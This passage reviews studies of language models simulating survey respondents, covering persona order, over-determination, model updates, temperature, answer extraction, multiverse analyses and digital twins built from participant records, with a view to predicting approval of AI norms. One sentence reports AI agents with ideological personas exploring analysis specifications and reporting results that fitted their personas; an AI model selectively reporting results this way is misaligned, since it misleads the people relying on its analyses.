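Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026), in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?*, changed only the order of the facts describing each person, keeping the facts and their wording the same. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo predict how 200 respondents to the 2021 Cooperative Election Study, a large US survey, answered 30 policy questions. They repeated this 100 times, each time with the demographic and ideological facts in a random order.

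A question's topline is the overall share of the simulated sample that supported the policy. The gap between the lowest and highest topline for a question ranged from 5.9 points, on increasing border patrols, to 19.9 points, on an abortion question. The gap exceeded ten points on 13 of the 30 questions.

| Policy | Lowest support | Average support | Highest support | Standard deviation, in points |
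|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion: rape, incest or mother's life | 21.2% | 30.6% | 41.1% | 4.0 |
| Abortion: life of mother | 13.3% | 22.7% | 32.0% | 3.7 |
| Decrease police spending | 36.2% | 45.0% | 52.3% | 3.4 |
| Join the Trans-Pacific Partnership | 44.4% | 52.1% | 58.4% | 2.8 |
| Ban assault rifles | 50.3% | 55.4% | 59.4% | 1.9 |
| Increase border patrols | 32.1% | 34.6% | 38.1% | 1.3 |

Changing the description moved support across 50% on two questions, police spending and the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement. A majority of the same 200 people could therefore appear to support joining the agreement under one description and oppose it under another.

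The lowest and highest of 100 results are extremes, and the standard deviations show that a typical result was much closer to the average. Some of the variation may also be chance, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Shor and colleagues do not report any repeated runs with the order held fixed, which would have shown how much. But it is possible to work out an upper limit. If the 200 answers are independent random draws and average support is p, chance alone can produce a standard deviation of at most

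√(p(1 − p) ÷ 200)

This limit is 3.3 points for the first abortion question in the table and 3.0 for the second. The observed values are higher, at 4.0 and 3.7, so the order very probably had an effect of its own. For the trade agreement, the limit is 3.5 points, above the observed 2.8, so chance could in principle explain the variation there. That would require a lot of chance variation, though, because the limit applies only if the model is equally unsure about every respondent.

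The paper is an unfinished draft, and this test covers only GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is several generations old. Newer models may be less sensitive to order. Suchecki and Florès used newer models, but they listed the traits in the same order in every prompt, with personal values last. They acknowledge that this may have affected their results.

### When the persona dictates the answer

The traits in a persona usually predict a person's opinions only weakly. People of the same age, sex, country and income disagree about most things. Suchecki and Florès found that models treat these traits as much more informative than they are, and call this over-determination.

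Each of their personas contained 31 traits of a real respondent. These were the person's country, nine facts about their life, such as age, education and health, and their answers to 21 questions about personal values, such as how important it is to be rich or to follow traditions. Suchecki and Florès then used a regression to predict answers to the 15 attitude questions from the 31 traits, once for the real answers and once for each model's answers. They put the results on a common scale:

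explained variation = R² × Var(simulated answers) ÷ Var(real answers)

Here R² is the share of the variation in a set of answers that the traits can predict, and Var is the variance, which measures how spread out the answers are. For the real answers, the ratio of variances is 1, so the explained variation equals R².

| Average over 15 questions | Real respondents | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
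|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained by the traits | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.468 |
| Variation left unexplained | 0.808 | 0.255 | 0.147 |
| Share of explained variation due to personal values | 37.1% | 52.9% | 69.9% |
| Share of explained variation due to country | 32.3% | 13.8% | 8.9% |
| Share of answers in the most common category | 29.8% | 46.5% | 45.6% |

The traits produced 3.2 times as much variation in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. On whether children should learn obedience above all, the traits produced more variation in each model's answers than real respondents showed in total. The models' answers lacked most of the variation found among real people with the same profile. Repeating the same prompt to GPT-5-mini produced only 12% as much variation as was missing.

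Both models relied most on traits that resembled the question. When the question was whether the government should reduce income differences, the persona's view on equal treatment accounted for 67.0% of the explained variation in GPT-5-mini's answers. Among real respondents, that view accounted for 14.1% and country for 35.6%. The models also gave heavy weight to caring for nature when the question was about responsibility for climate change. The prompt's layout may explain some of this, because the values came directly before the question.

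Adding one trait that resembles the statement to a persona can therefore change the prediction a great deal. One of the 21 values, for example, is that the government should be strong and ensure safety. If a consultation included this value in each persona and then asked about a norm requiring safety tests for AI systems, that one line might determine most of the answers. Nobody has tested this example, but Suchecki and Florès found the same pattern on redistribution and climate.

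For 1,000 personas, they also removed the three traits that had most influenced GPT-5-mini's answer to each question. About half of the explained variation disappeared, and the remaining traits made up for only 14–19% of what the missing ones had contributed. Leaving a few lines out of a persona can therefore make the simulated public look considerably more uniform.

Over-determination does not occur on every question. The persona had little effect when GPT-5-mini's simulated respondents were asked how interested they were in politics. 88.6% of them answered "quite interested", compared with 33.2% of real respondents.

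In the United States, the simulated person's party matters most. Shor and colleagues found that models relied heavily on it across all the policy questions in the study. GPT-3.5 Turbo's estimates of support were wrong by an average of 10.3 points for the whole sample, but by 17.6 for Democrats and 29.5 for Republicans. The whole-sample error was smaller because errors for the different groups partly cancelled out, which might not happen in a sample with a different mix of parties.

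A more detailed description of a person does not necessarily make the predictions accurate. Suchecki and Florès summarise a set of 19 studies in which the answers of digital twins built from long individual records correlated at only about 0.2 with those of the real people.

### Choosing better traits

If a few traits determine most of the prediction, it makes sense to choose them carefully. Fröhling and colleagues compared several ways of choosing five traits for a persona, using four surveys from the United States and Germany, six Llama and Qwen models, and 20 target questions per survey. The traits could come from any of the other questions in the survey, including those about attitudes and behaviour.

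The best way to choose traits for a persona was to pick the five survey questions whose answers correlated most strongly with answers to the target question. Picking questions by their importance in a statistical prediction model also worked well. Both methods beat asking a language model which traits would be most useful. The models' choices also varied between runs, so organisers who let a model choose the traits could get different personas each time. Even with Llama-3.3-70B, the most consistent model, the most frequent choice appeared in only 58% of runs on average.

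The correlation method needs data from people who have already answered the target question or a similar one. For a new AI norm, such data may not exist, in which case organisers would have to run a small survey first. Adding every available trait is a poor substitute. Fröhling and colleagues cite work by Luz de Araujo and colleagues in which irrelevant details, such as a favourite colour, lowered models' performance by up to 30 percentage points, although on tasks with correct answers rather than on opinions.

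In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) described simulated people by their values instead of their demographic traits. They turned World Values Survey respondents' answers to a set of value questions into short written descriptions, covering ten countries, and had 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, use these to predict answers to other questions. For most combinations of model and country, the models predicted the average answer more accurately with value personas than with demographic personas, a country label alone, or a request to answer as a typical human. The improvement was largest for countries that are rare in training data, such as Ghana.

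This fits with over-determination better than it may seem, because a model that relies heavily on values can get the average right if the sample contains the right mix of values, and still be wrong about individuals. Abels and colleagues claim accuracy only for averages, and their simulated answers were much less varied than real ones until they applied a statistical correction. Some of the test questions were also close to the values in the personas. For example, the value questions cover attitudes to religion, and one test question is about how important religion is.

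Abels and colleagues also found that the models' predictions were substantially worse when the prompt gave the simulated person's values as a list of example questions and answers instead of a written description.

By contrast, Abels and colleagues tried 14 versions of the general instruction that came with the description and report that the wording had "only a modest effect on performance". One version told the model to prefer moderate answers when uncertain, while another told it to be decisive because people rarely choose the middle of a scale.

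This is the clearest evidence for stable persona prompts, but Abels and colleagues describe it as a test of prompts that name a country, not of full personas. They also measured the size of the error, not how much the answers changed. If half of a population approves of a norm, predictions of 45% and 55% have the same error, but only the second predicts a majority.

### Life stories written by a model

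A writer may ask a model to add detail to a persona that has only four or five traits. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, with about a million personas at four levels of detail. The most basic personas contained traits from US census data, such as age, sex, race and state. At the second level, a model added facts such as income, education and occupation, chosen from fixed lists. At the third, it added more subjective traits in its own words, including political affiliation and leisure interests. At the fourth, it started again from the census traits and wrote a free description of the person.

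Li and colleagues created 1,000 personas of each kind for every state and simulated their votes in the 2016, 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. The basic personas came closest to the real results. As the models wrote more of the persona, the simulated vote moved to the left. When Llama 3.1 70B was used to write the personas and answer as them, the Democratic candidate won every state in the 2024 simulation, although the Republican candidate won the real election. The 2016 and 2020 simulations also moved left, even though the models had probably seen those results in training.

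The same drift occurred when one model wrote the personas and another answered as them, so the descriptions cause part of the drift. But the direction can depend on the model, as Yi-34B leaned strongly to the right.

Li and colleagues point to the tone of the descriptions as a likely cause. The longer ones were more positive and subjective, with frequent words such as "proud", "love" and "community", and rarely mentioned hardship. There may also be a simpler cause. The model fills in the person's politics itself, so if it makes too many people Democrats, the simulated vote will lean too Democratic. The experiments do not separate these two explanations.

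The drift also appeared outside elections. With more model-written detail, personas became more likely to choose an expensive, environmentally friendly car over a cheaper one, and a humanities degree over one in science or engineering. These results show that the choices changed, but not whether they were wrong, because there were no human answers to compare them with. Li and colleagues also compared simulated answers to 500 Pew questions with real ones. The kind of persona again affected how closely they matched, more so on some topics than on others.

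A model may still be suitable for writing some parts of a persona. Abels and colleagues also had language models write their value descriptions, and the choice between GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made no significant difference. But those models were rewording answers that real people had given. In the experiments by Li and colleagues, the model had to invent a person's income, politics and outlook from a few census traits, and its inventions were skewed in one direction.

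Li and colleagues tried several prompts that encouraged neutrality and discouraged stereotypes, but these did not remove the drift or make a substantial difference in performance.

### Is a persona better than no persona?

In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tested whether personas improve predictions by comparing prompts that were identical except for the persona. They used 31 questions and more than 2,300 American respondents from the World Values Survey. The personas included eight traits, among them age, education, income, religion and ethnicity.

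Llama-2-13B matched the real person's answer 37.0% of the time without a persona and 36.6% with one. Qwen3-4B matched it 39.1% of the time without a persona and 39.8% with one. Neither difference was statistically significant, and random guessing would have matched 27.3% of the time. The persona changed the match rate little on most questions but a lot on a few. Among groups of respondents, the largest changes tended to be in small groups. For example, Llama-2-13B's match rate for respondents who had never had a job fell from 39.2% to 30.6% when the prompt described them.

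Fröhling and colleagues got more favourable results, with personas giving better predictions than prompts without one, whichever way they chose the traits. The personas worked best on questions that divided people, while prompts without a persona did best on questions where most people agreed.

Fröhling and colleagues chose traits to suit each question, while Taday Morocho and colleagues used the same eight demographic traits throughout. Fröhling and colleagues compared the overall distribution of the model's answers with the real one, whereas Taday Morocho and colleagues counted how often the model matched an individual's answer.

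Personas can make a model's estimate of overall support more accurate but its predictions about individuals less accurate. If 60 out of 100 people approve of a statement, a model without personas might predict that all 100 do. It would be right about 60 people, but its estimate of support would be 100%. With personas, the model might predict that 60 people approve but choose them at random. Its estimate of support would then be exactly right, but it would be right about only 52 people on average, since 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52.

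The results of Fröhling and colleagues are more relevant to a consultation that publishes only a total. The evidence that demographic personas help match individuals is weak. Both studies used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so the comparison could differ for the strongest current systems.

Even for totals, the organisers would need to know whether a statement is contested to tell how much a persona is likely to help. Fröhling and colleagues measured disagreement from real answers, which do not yet exist for a newly drafted AI norm.

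## How much does the result change with the model, and with all the choices together?

Anyone who predicts approval must also choose a model, set how random its answers are or how long it reasons, and decide how to turn its output into one of the permitted answers. In one comparison, the average error on the same questions ranged from 4 to 23 percentage points depending on the model. The effect of one choice also often depends on the others. Organisers may regard these choices as technical details and leave them out of a published result.

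### Different models, same questions

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center published a test of "digital twins", simulated respondents that each copy a real respondent's profile. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins estimated the public mood poorly, with especially large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. The results also changed with the AI model. A chapter of the same report, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026), adds that simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. In a consultation, overstating agreement in this way could make a contested norm look like a consensus.

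The survey company Verasight has published error figures for several models. Morris's *Your Polls On ChatGPT* gives average errors from 4 points for the best model to 23 for the worst. According to FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025), the questions were about approval of President Trump and the "generic ballot", which asks which party people would vote for in elections to Congress. If 60% of people supported a statement, an estimate that was off by 4 points would still show a majority, but one that was off by 23 could show only 37% support. Even the best model overstated disapproval of Trump, and it almost never answered "don't know", although about 3% of people did. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in finding such errors.

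*The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models to simulate* (Cummins, 2025) found no advantage for newer models in two studies of simulated survey answers, so choosing the newest model is not a safe way to avoid large errors.

*When LLMs Speak for Groups* (Ratto, 2026) compared three leading models with ten surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for particular groups were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average answer. The models sometimes misrepresented the same group in different ways on the same question, so a correction that works for one model could make another's predictions worse.

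Simulating more people reduces random error, but not error that comes from the model or the prompt.

### The same product three months later

A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same, because the company that runs it can change the underlying system. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, documented an early case with ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo. They built personas from 7,530 respondents to the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies. The model simulated each person 30 times, rating feelings toward groups such as Democrats, Muslims and immigrants from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

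Bisbee and colleagues ran the same prompt in April 2023 and again in July, and the answers differed significantly. OpenAI had updated the model on 25 June. The older version was available only until September 2023, so nobody could repeat the original study after that. A participant who disputes a consultation's predictions a year later could likewise be unable to reproduce them. Organisers can avoid this problem by using a model whose weights they can download and keep.

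The simulated average ratings were close to those of real respondents, but the estimated effects of individual traits were often wrong. Bisbee and colleagues used regressions to estimate how much each trait, such as age or party, changes a person's rating when the other traits stay the same. In the simulated data, 48% of these estimates differed significantly from the human ones, and 32% of those, or about 15% of all the estimates, had the opposite sign.

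### Temperature and reasoning effort

Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of tokens is. If an answer consists of a single token and option i has probability pᵢ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature T is

pᵢ(T) = pᵢ^(1/T) ÷ Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature above 1 makes the options' probabilities more equal, and one below 1 favours the most probable option. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability that the model chooses that option approaches 1.

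The temperature setting can change whether a majority is predicted to approve a statement, even if the model's probabilities stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives 60 participants a 0.55 probability of approving a statement and the other 40 a probability of 0.10. At temperature 0, a probability of 0.55 counts the same as certainty, so the model predicts approval for all of the first group and none of the second, and support is 60%. At temperature 1, expected support is 0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.10, or 37%.

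Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and a reasoning-effort setting controls how much they write. More reasoning does not reliably improve simulated opinions. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* describes upgrading to GPT-5 with written reasoning and adding information about voter turnout and one of the respondent's attitudes. These changes sometimes made the predictions less accurate, and one estimate of immigration attitudes was off by 11.3 points. Because Verasight made the changes together, the reasoning may not have caused the decline.

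### Getting a closed answer out of the model

A survey question usually has a fixed list of answers, but a language model produces free text. *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of getting a model's answer to match one on the list. The study used ten open models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to generate 32 million simulated answers to questions from four political surveys in the United States and Germany.

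They used the macro-average F1 score to measure how accurately a model predicted individuals' answers. This score runs from 0 to 1 and gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. They also checked whether a model gave the same answer when the options were written in full or as letters, and when they were listed in their original or reversed order. They measured this agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 if the answers always match and 0 if they match no more often than chance.

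| Method | How it produces an answer | Gain in F1 over the first method, 2016 US vote | Agreement across answer lists, models with 32–70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | Reads the probability of each option from the first token | – | 0.27 |
| First-token restricted | Does the same, but allows only tokens from valid options | 0.082 | 0.53 |
| Answer prefix | Reads the probabilities after the words "My answer is" | 0.013 (not significant) | 0.32 |
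| Restricted choice | Makes the model write one valid option | 0.148 | 0.74 |
| Restricted reasoning | Makes the model reason first, then write one valid option | 0.138 | 0.69 |
| Verbalized distribution | Makes the model write a probability for every option | 0.118 | 0.60 |
| Open-ended classification | Lets the model write freely, then has it sort the text into an option | 0.127 | 0.76 |
| Open-ended distribution | Lets the model write freely, then has it convert the text into probabilities | 0.114 | 0.69 |

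The differences were even larger for German elections, where restricted choice scored 0.242 higher than first-token probabilities in 2017 and 0.218 higher in 2025. Part of the gap comes from formatting failures. Methods based on token probabilities gave invalid answers more often, and Ahnert and colleagues counted these as wrong.

Predicting approval is more like predicting answers to the fourth survey, which asked Americans about social and cultural change on a five-point scale. The method mattered much less in that survey. Restricted reasoning gained 0.052 and restricted choice gained an insignificant 0.015, while first-token restricted did slightly worse than the simplest method. Temperature had no clear effect on individual accuracy in any survey, although this is little evidence about its effect on totals.

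The best method also depends on what the organisers want to know. Restricted choice was the most accurate about individuals overall, but asking the model to write out a probability for every option came closest to the real distribution of answers within groups. An organiser who reports only total support might therefore reasonably choose a different method from one who tells each participant their predicted view, and the two could publish different figures for the same statement.

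Fish and colleagues' discriminative query reads token probabilities, as do the least stable methods in the table. But the query may be more stable than the table suggests, because Fish and colleagues used GPT-4o and gave it participant records, while Ahnert and colleagues used smaller models and short personas.

### Running every defensible specification

Most of these experiments change one choice and hold the others fixed, but an organiser makes all the choices at once. Five models, four question wordings, three persona formats and two answer orders give 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 120 possible combinations.

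In a multiverse analysis, researchers list the specifications they could reasonably defend, run them all and examine the full set of results. They often plot the results as a specification curve, with one point for each specification, sorted from lowest to highest. A grid below the curve marks which choices produced each point. A nearly flat curve means the choices hardly matter. If the marks for one model cluster at the high end, that model tends to produce high results.

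Reporting the full curve protects readers against selective reporting. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents with pro- or anti-immigration personas analyzed a question about immigration and welfare. They explored different sets of specifications and then reported results that fitted their personas. The paper's curve for this question covers seven choices, including the statistical method and the countries in the sample.

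A multiverse also makes it possible to compare the influence of different choices. Eta squared, written η², is the share of the total variance in the results that one choice accounts for:

η² = Σⱼ nⱼ(ȳⱼ − ȳ)² ÷ Σᵢ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the result of specification i, and ȳ is the average of all the results. ȳⱼ is the average result with option j of the choice, such as one of the models, and nⱼ is the number of specifications that use that option. η² for the model is 0 if every model has the same average result, and 1 if the model completely determines the result.

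A small invented example shows how to calculate it. Two models predict support for the same norm with two wordings:

| | "Should" | "Must" |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 60% |
| Model B | 50% | 50% |

The average is 50%, and the squared distances from it add up to 100 + 100 + 0 + 0 = 200. The two wordings average 45% and 55%, so the top of the formula is 2 × 25 + 2 × 25 = 100, and η² for wording is 100/200 = 0.5. Both models average 50%, so η² for the model is 0.

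The model still matters, because the wording moves model A by 20 points and model B not at all. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one choice depends on another, and here it accounts for the other half of the variance. The value of η² also depends on which alternatives the researchers include. One very unusual model would raise the model's share of the variance, even if no organiser would use it.

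### 252 ways to simulate 85 people

Cummins applied this approach to 85 people who had completed two questionnaires from social psychology. One has six items and measures how strongly a person believes that people generally get what they deserve. The other compares a person's "gut feelings" towards African-Americans and European-Americans, each rated from 1 to 10.

Cummins varied four choices:

- The model was one of nine, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-5-mini and Llama-3.3-70B.
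- The temperature was 0, 0.5, 1 or 1.5 for five of the models, and the reasoning effort was low or high for the other four.
- The persona contained no demographic details, only age and gender, or an extensive description.
- The model answered all the items in one prompt, one questionnaire at a time or one item at a time.

This gives (5 × 4 + 4 × 2) × 3 × 3 = 252 specifications. Cummins judged them on whether they ranked the participants correctly, reproduced the spread of scores, and found the right correlation between the two questionnaires.

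No specification ranked people well. Across specifications, the correlation between simulated and real scores ranged from −0.24 to 0.40 for belief in a just world and from −0.29 to 0.22 for gut feelings. A negative correlation means that the model tended to give higher scores to people who had actually scored lower. Extensive personas usually improved the ranking.

To judge the spread of scores, Cummins measured the Wasserstein distance between simulated and real answers. For comparison, Cummins repeatedly split the human sample in half and measured the distance between the halves.

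| Questionnaire | Distance between human halves | Average distance between simulated and real scores | Middle 95% of specifications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in a just world | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.04 to 0.36 |
| Gut feelings | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.03 to 0.12 |

A few specifications therefore matched people about as well as other people did, while others were several times further away.

The results varied most on the third criterion. The two questionnaires had a correlation of 0.26 among the real participants, but the simulated correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.78. Depending on the specification, a researcher could report a strong positive relationship or a moderate negative one. The specification closest to the real correlation, at 0.24, used GPT-3.5 Turbo at temperature 1 with extensive personas and one item per prompt. Changing only the temperature gave correlations of 0.17 at temperature 0,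 zero at 0.5 and −0.18 at 1.5.

Some of that movement may be chance, because a correlation based on 85 simulated people is imprecise. But Cummins also separately analyzed the specifications with temperature 0, where a model's answers vary little between runs. These still covered the full range from −0.40 to 0.78, so randomness in the model's answers can't explain most of the spread.

No specification worked well on every criterion. Specifications that ranked people more accurately on belief in a just world tended to be slightly worse at finding the correlation between the questionnaires. How well a specification reproduced the spread of scores on one questionnaire was not significantly related to how well it did so on the other. An organiser who picks a specification because it predicts totals accurately therefore has little reason to trust its predictions about individuals.

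The small human sample is the main weakness of this study. With 85 people, the real correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.45. When Cummins used one half of the participants to estimate the correlation in the other half, the typical error was 0.24, compared with 0.26 for a typical specification. By that standard, simulation was about as accurate as a survey of 42 or 43 people. The specification that most often beat the human half-sample gave the model no demographic information, so it could not have been simulating these particular participants.

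Testing on some real data first did not reliably identify the best specification either. Cummins chose the specification that best matched the correlation in half the participants, where its error was 0.003. Its error in the other half was 0.381.

### A published result under 66 specifications

Cummins chose the questionnaires in the first study arbitrarily. For a second study, Cummins returned to one of the experiments by Argyle and colleagues that had made silicon samples popular. In that experiment, GPT-3 received a person's answers to all but one of eleven items from the 2016 American National Election Studies and predicted the missing answer. The items included gender, church attendance, political interest and presidential vote.

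Argyle and colleagues tested whether the simulated answers were related to one another in the same way as the real ones. For each pair of items, they calculated Cramér's V, which is 0 if two items are unrelated and 1 if one completely determines the other, in both the real and the simulated answers. The correlation between the two sets of values is 0.72 in their original data, which suggests that GPT-3 had captured much of the structure of American opinion.

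Cummins repeated the test with 500 of the respondents and 66 specifications. Each specification combined one of four newer models, at a set temperature or reasoning effort, with one of three prompt formats and either all the remaining answers or a shorter profile without explicitly political items. Only 53 specifications gave enough usable answers, partly because some models refused to predict a person's gender, age or race. Among those 53, the correlation ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58.

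The highest correlation, 0.84, needs some caution because it must come from fewer than 100 of the 500 respondents. Among specifications with complete answers for at least 100 people, the highest was 0.78, while the lowest was still 0.23. Leaving out gender, age and race as targets made all 66 specifications usable, but the correlations then ranged more widely, from 0.01 to 0.86.

The best specification used GPT-3.5 Turbo at temperature 1.5, a narrative description and all the available answers. In the first study, the same model and temperature with extensive personas did worse than most at finding the correlation between the two questionnaires. Success in one simulation is therefore weak evidence that the same settings will work in another. This is a particular problem for AI norms, because the surveys that organisers could use to choose a specification will mostly be about other topics.

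### When wording matters more than the model

Cummins measured how well simulations matched people. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh calculated how much each choice contributed to the variation in the answers. They varied the model, persona, question framing, system instruction style, temperature and number of worked examples in the prompt. Their multiverse had 2,592 cells and six models, with 600 specifications on three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies.

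On gun control, framing had the largest influence, explaining 16% of the variance (η² = 0.160). The model came next with 6.5%, and the rest came from the other choices, interactions and chance. On the other two questions, the model had the largest influence. An organiser therefore can't tell in advance whether to check the framing or the model more carefully.

The direction of the difference between simulated Democrats and Republicans was much more stable. It was as expected in 95% of cases on two of the questions and in 83% on the third. But on the questions that Crainic and colleagues considered well posed, the simulated gap was 1.71 to 2.17 times the real one. At that rate, a real gap of 30 points would become 51 to 65 points in the simulation.

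Exaggerating the gap between parties can also distort the estimate of overall support. Suppose that 65% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans approve of a norm, and a model doubles the gap by predicting 80% and 20%. In a sample with equal numbers from each party, support is 50% either way. In a sample with 60% Democrats and 40% Republicans, real support is 53%, but the model predicts 56%. This error grows as the sample becomes more uneven.

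### One change, 76 points or 1

The largest interaction comes from a game rather than a survey. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), language models played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player receives 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player receives 5 and the other receives nothing.

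Ye and colleagues used personas that described a strategic player who wanted to maximise its own payoff. They varied only whether the description was written as plain prose, a bullet list or a table, and ran each version 30 times. Switching between two of these layouts changed the cooperation rate by 76 percentage points in GPT-5.2, but by only 1 point in another leading model.

If both shifts went in the same direction, the average effect of the layout would be 38.5 points, far below the effect on GPT-5.2 and far above the effect on the other model. An organiser who tests a prompt on one model therefore learns little about how it will behave on another, and has to repeat the tests after changing models.

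The 76 points are probably not a good guide to the size of the effect in a consultation. A player sees what happened in earlier rounds, so a small difference at the start can grow as the game continues, which Ye and colleagues call a butterfly effect. An approval prediction is usually a single answer, so a difference has no later rounds in which to grow. In the persona experiments by Lutz and colleagues, changing the format had a much smaller average effect on survey answers.

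The interaction could still occur with single answers. In Fish and colleagues' query, for example, replacing GPT-4o with a stronger model might improve the predictions, but it could also change how the phrase "full opinion" or the order of the participant's answers affects them.

### Directions survive better than levels

Simulated samples are most reliable for finding the direction of large, familiar differences. In the study by Crainic and colleagues, the partisan gap kept its direction under most specifications. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* concludes that even the strongest simulation the company could build recovers the broad pattern of partisan opinion only on a narrow set of prominent political questions.

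Models reproduce smaller or less familiar relationships less reliably. The correlation of 0.26 in Cummins's first study changed sign between specifications, and many of the trait effects in the data from Bisbee and colleagues had the wrong sign. Many differences of opinion about AI norms may also be small or unfamiliar, because public positions on these norms are newer and less closely tied to party.

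Exact shares are less reliable still, even on subjects with abundant data. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compares predictions for 14 races with the results. Synthetic data missed the margin between the two main candidates by 8.3 points, and averages of real polls from the same day missed it by 6.4. Both figures are root-mean-square errors, which give extra weight to large misses. An 8.3-point error in the margin is an error of about 4 points in each candidate's share, since one candidate's gain is the other's loss.

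Four points is a respectable result, but American elections are an easy case because a model can draw on decades of results and frequent polls, neither of which exists for a consultation on a new AI norm. A simulated finding that Democrats favour stricter gun laws more than Republicans do would probably hold with a different model or prompt, but a finding that 54% of the public supports a particular rule for chatbots might not. The organisers could not tell whether it would from running a single specification.

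## Are predictions steadier when the model sees a participant's own words and ratings?

Most of the evidence so far comes from personas, but a consultation often has a record of participants' own words and ratings. Giving the model these records usually makes its predictions about individuals somewhat more accurate. It does less to correct errors in a statement's predicted total support, and there is little evidence on whether it makes predictions change less when the wording changes.

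### What a record adds and what it leaves open

Past ratings show how a participant uses the scale. If someone has rated five statements and never gone above "well", those ratings are evidence against predicting "exceptionally" for the sixth.

A record of a participant's own words and ratings might also make predictions steadier. Research on order effects suggests that answer order matters mainly when a model is uncertain. If so, a record that reduces the model's uncertainty should also reduce the effect of order.

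But the organisers still have to select, arrange and perhaps summarise the record. According to *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), language models use long prompts imperfectly, and their performance depends partly on where the relevant information appears. The order of material in a long record can therefore affect the predictions.

Some systems show the model only the past answers that most resemble each new statement, so rewording a statement could also change which answers the model sees.

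### Twins built from 500 answers

The largest test of predictions from records is *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025), which reports 19 studies with 164 outcomes, all registered in advance. The researchers invited back people who had already answered more than 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and demographics, this time for new studies on subjects such as privacy, hiring and news. To act as each person's digital twin, GPT-4.1 received that person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters, and answered the same new questions.

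Peng and colleagues measured accuracy as

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the twin's answer and the person's) ÷ (range of the scale)

A twin that answers 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the person answered 5 scores 0.833. The correlation between twins' and people's answers was also calculated for each outcome. It shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins who did too.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
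|---|---|---|
| None, answers drawn at random | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None, answers from GPT-4.1 | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The full record improved the correlation, but predictions based on it were not statistically significantly more accurate than those based on 14 demographic facts. Peng and colleagues explain how this can happen with an example of two people who have similar demographics and rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model given only demographic facts might predict 3 for both, while a model given the full records might predict 3 and 5. The second model puts the two people in the right order, but each prediction is still one point off.

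The second pair of predictions could be worse for a consultation that counts approvals. If approval starts at 5, neither person approves. The demographic predictions get this right, while the predictions from full records wrongly count one person as approving.

The twins' averages were also inaccurate, differing from people's averages by 0.352 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues calculate that asking ten real people would be about as accurate. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins' answers were on average 0.252 away from those of the people they represented, but only 0.175 away from the answers GPT-4.1 gave with no information about anyone. The model's default answers therefore still strongly influenced the twins' answers. If a new wording shifts those defaults, the twins' answers will probably shift too.

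Some of the errors bear directly on AI norms. The twins' answers were more accepting of algorithmic hiring than their human counterparts' answers, and rated online targeting as less intrusive. Peng and colleagues call this a "pro-technology" lean. Correlations were higher than average on outcomes about people and technology, so the twins' answers ranked people relatively well on these subjects even where the average answer was wrong. Predictions used in a consultation on AI could therefore do well in a ranking test and still overstate support for permissive rules.

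Overall performance changed little when Peng and colleagues tried other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and other temperatures. The best result came from GPT-4.1 at temperature 0, with a correlation of 0.232 and an accuracy of 0.752. A summary of about 13,000 characters performed about as well as the full record. These are average scores, though, so two setups with similar scores may give different answers to the same question.

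The twins also had a harder task than they would in a consultation. Much of their record was about personality and reasoning, while the new questions covered many other subjects. A participant's record in a consultation is much shorter but is usually about the same topic as the statement, which may be why Fish and colleagues got much better results on abortion.

### More information about each person

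Verasight, which sells surveys of real people, has tested the effect of adding parts of a person's record to a persona. In *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2025) compared four configurations on three questions. They started with GPT-4o and personas of 1,500 real respondents, then added voting records, switched to GPT-5, and finally added each person's view of tariffs.

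A different configuration was most accurate on each question. The best one for predicting votes for Congress came within one percentage point of the survey, but it was the worst for approval of President Trump. The extra attitudes made predictions about individuals match their real answers more often, but they did not fix the errors in the totals and sometimes made them worse. Morris and colleagues suspect that the model assigned undecided people to the wrong side.

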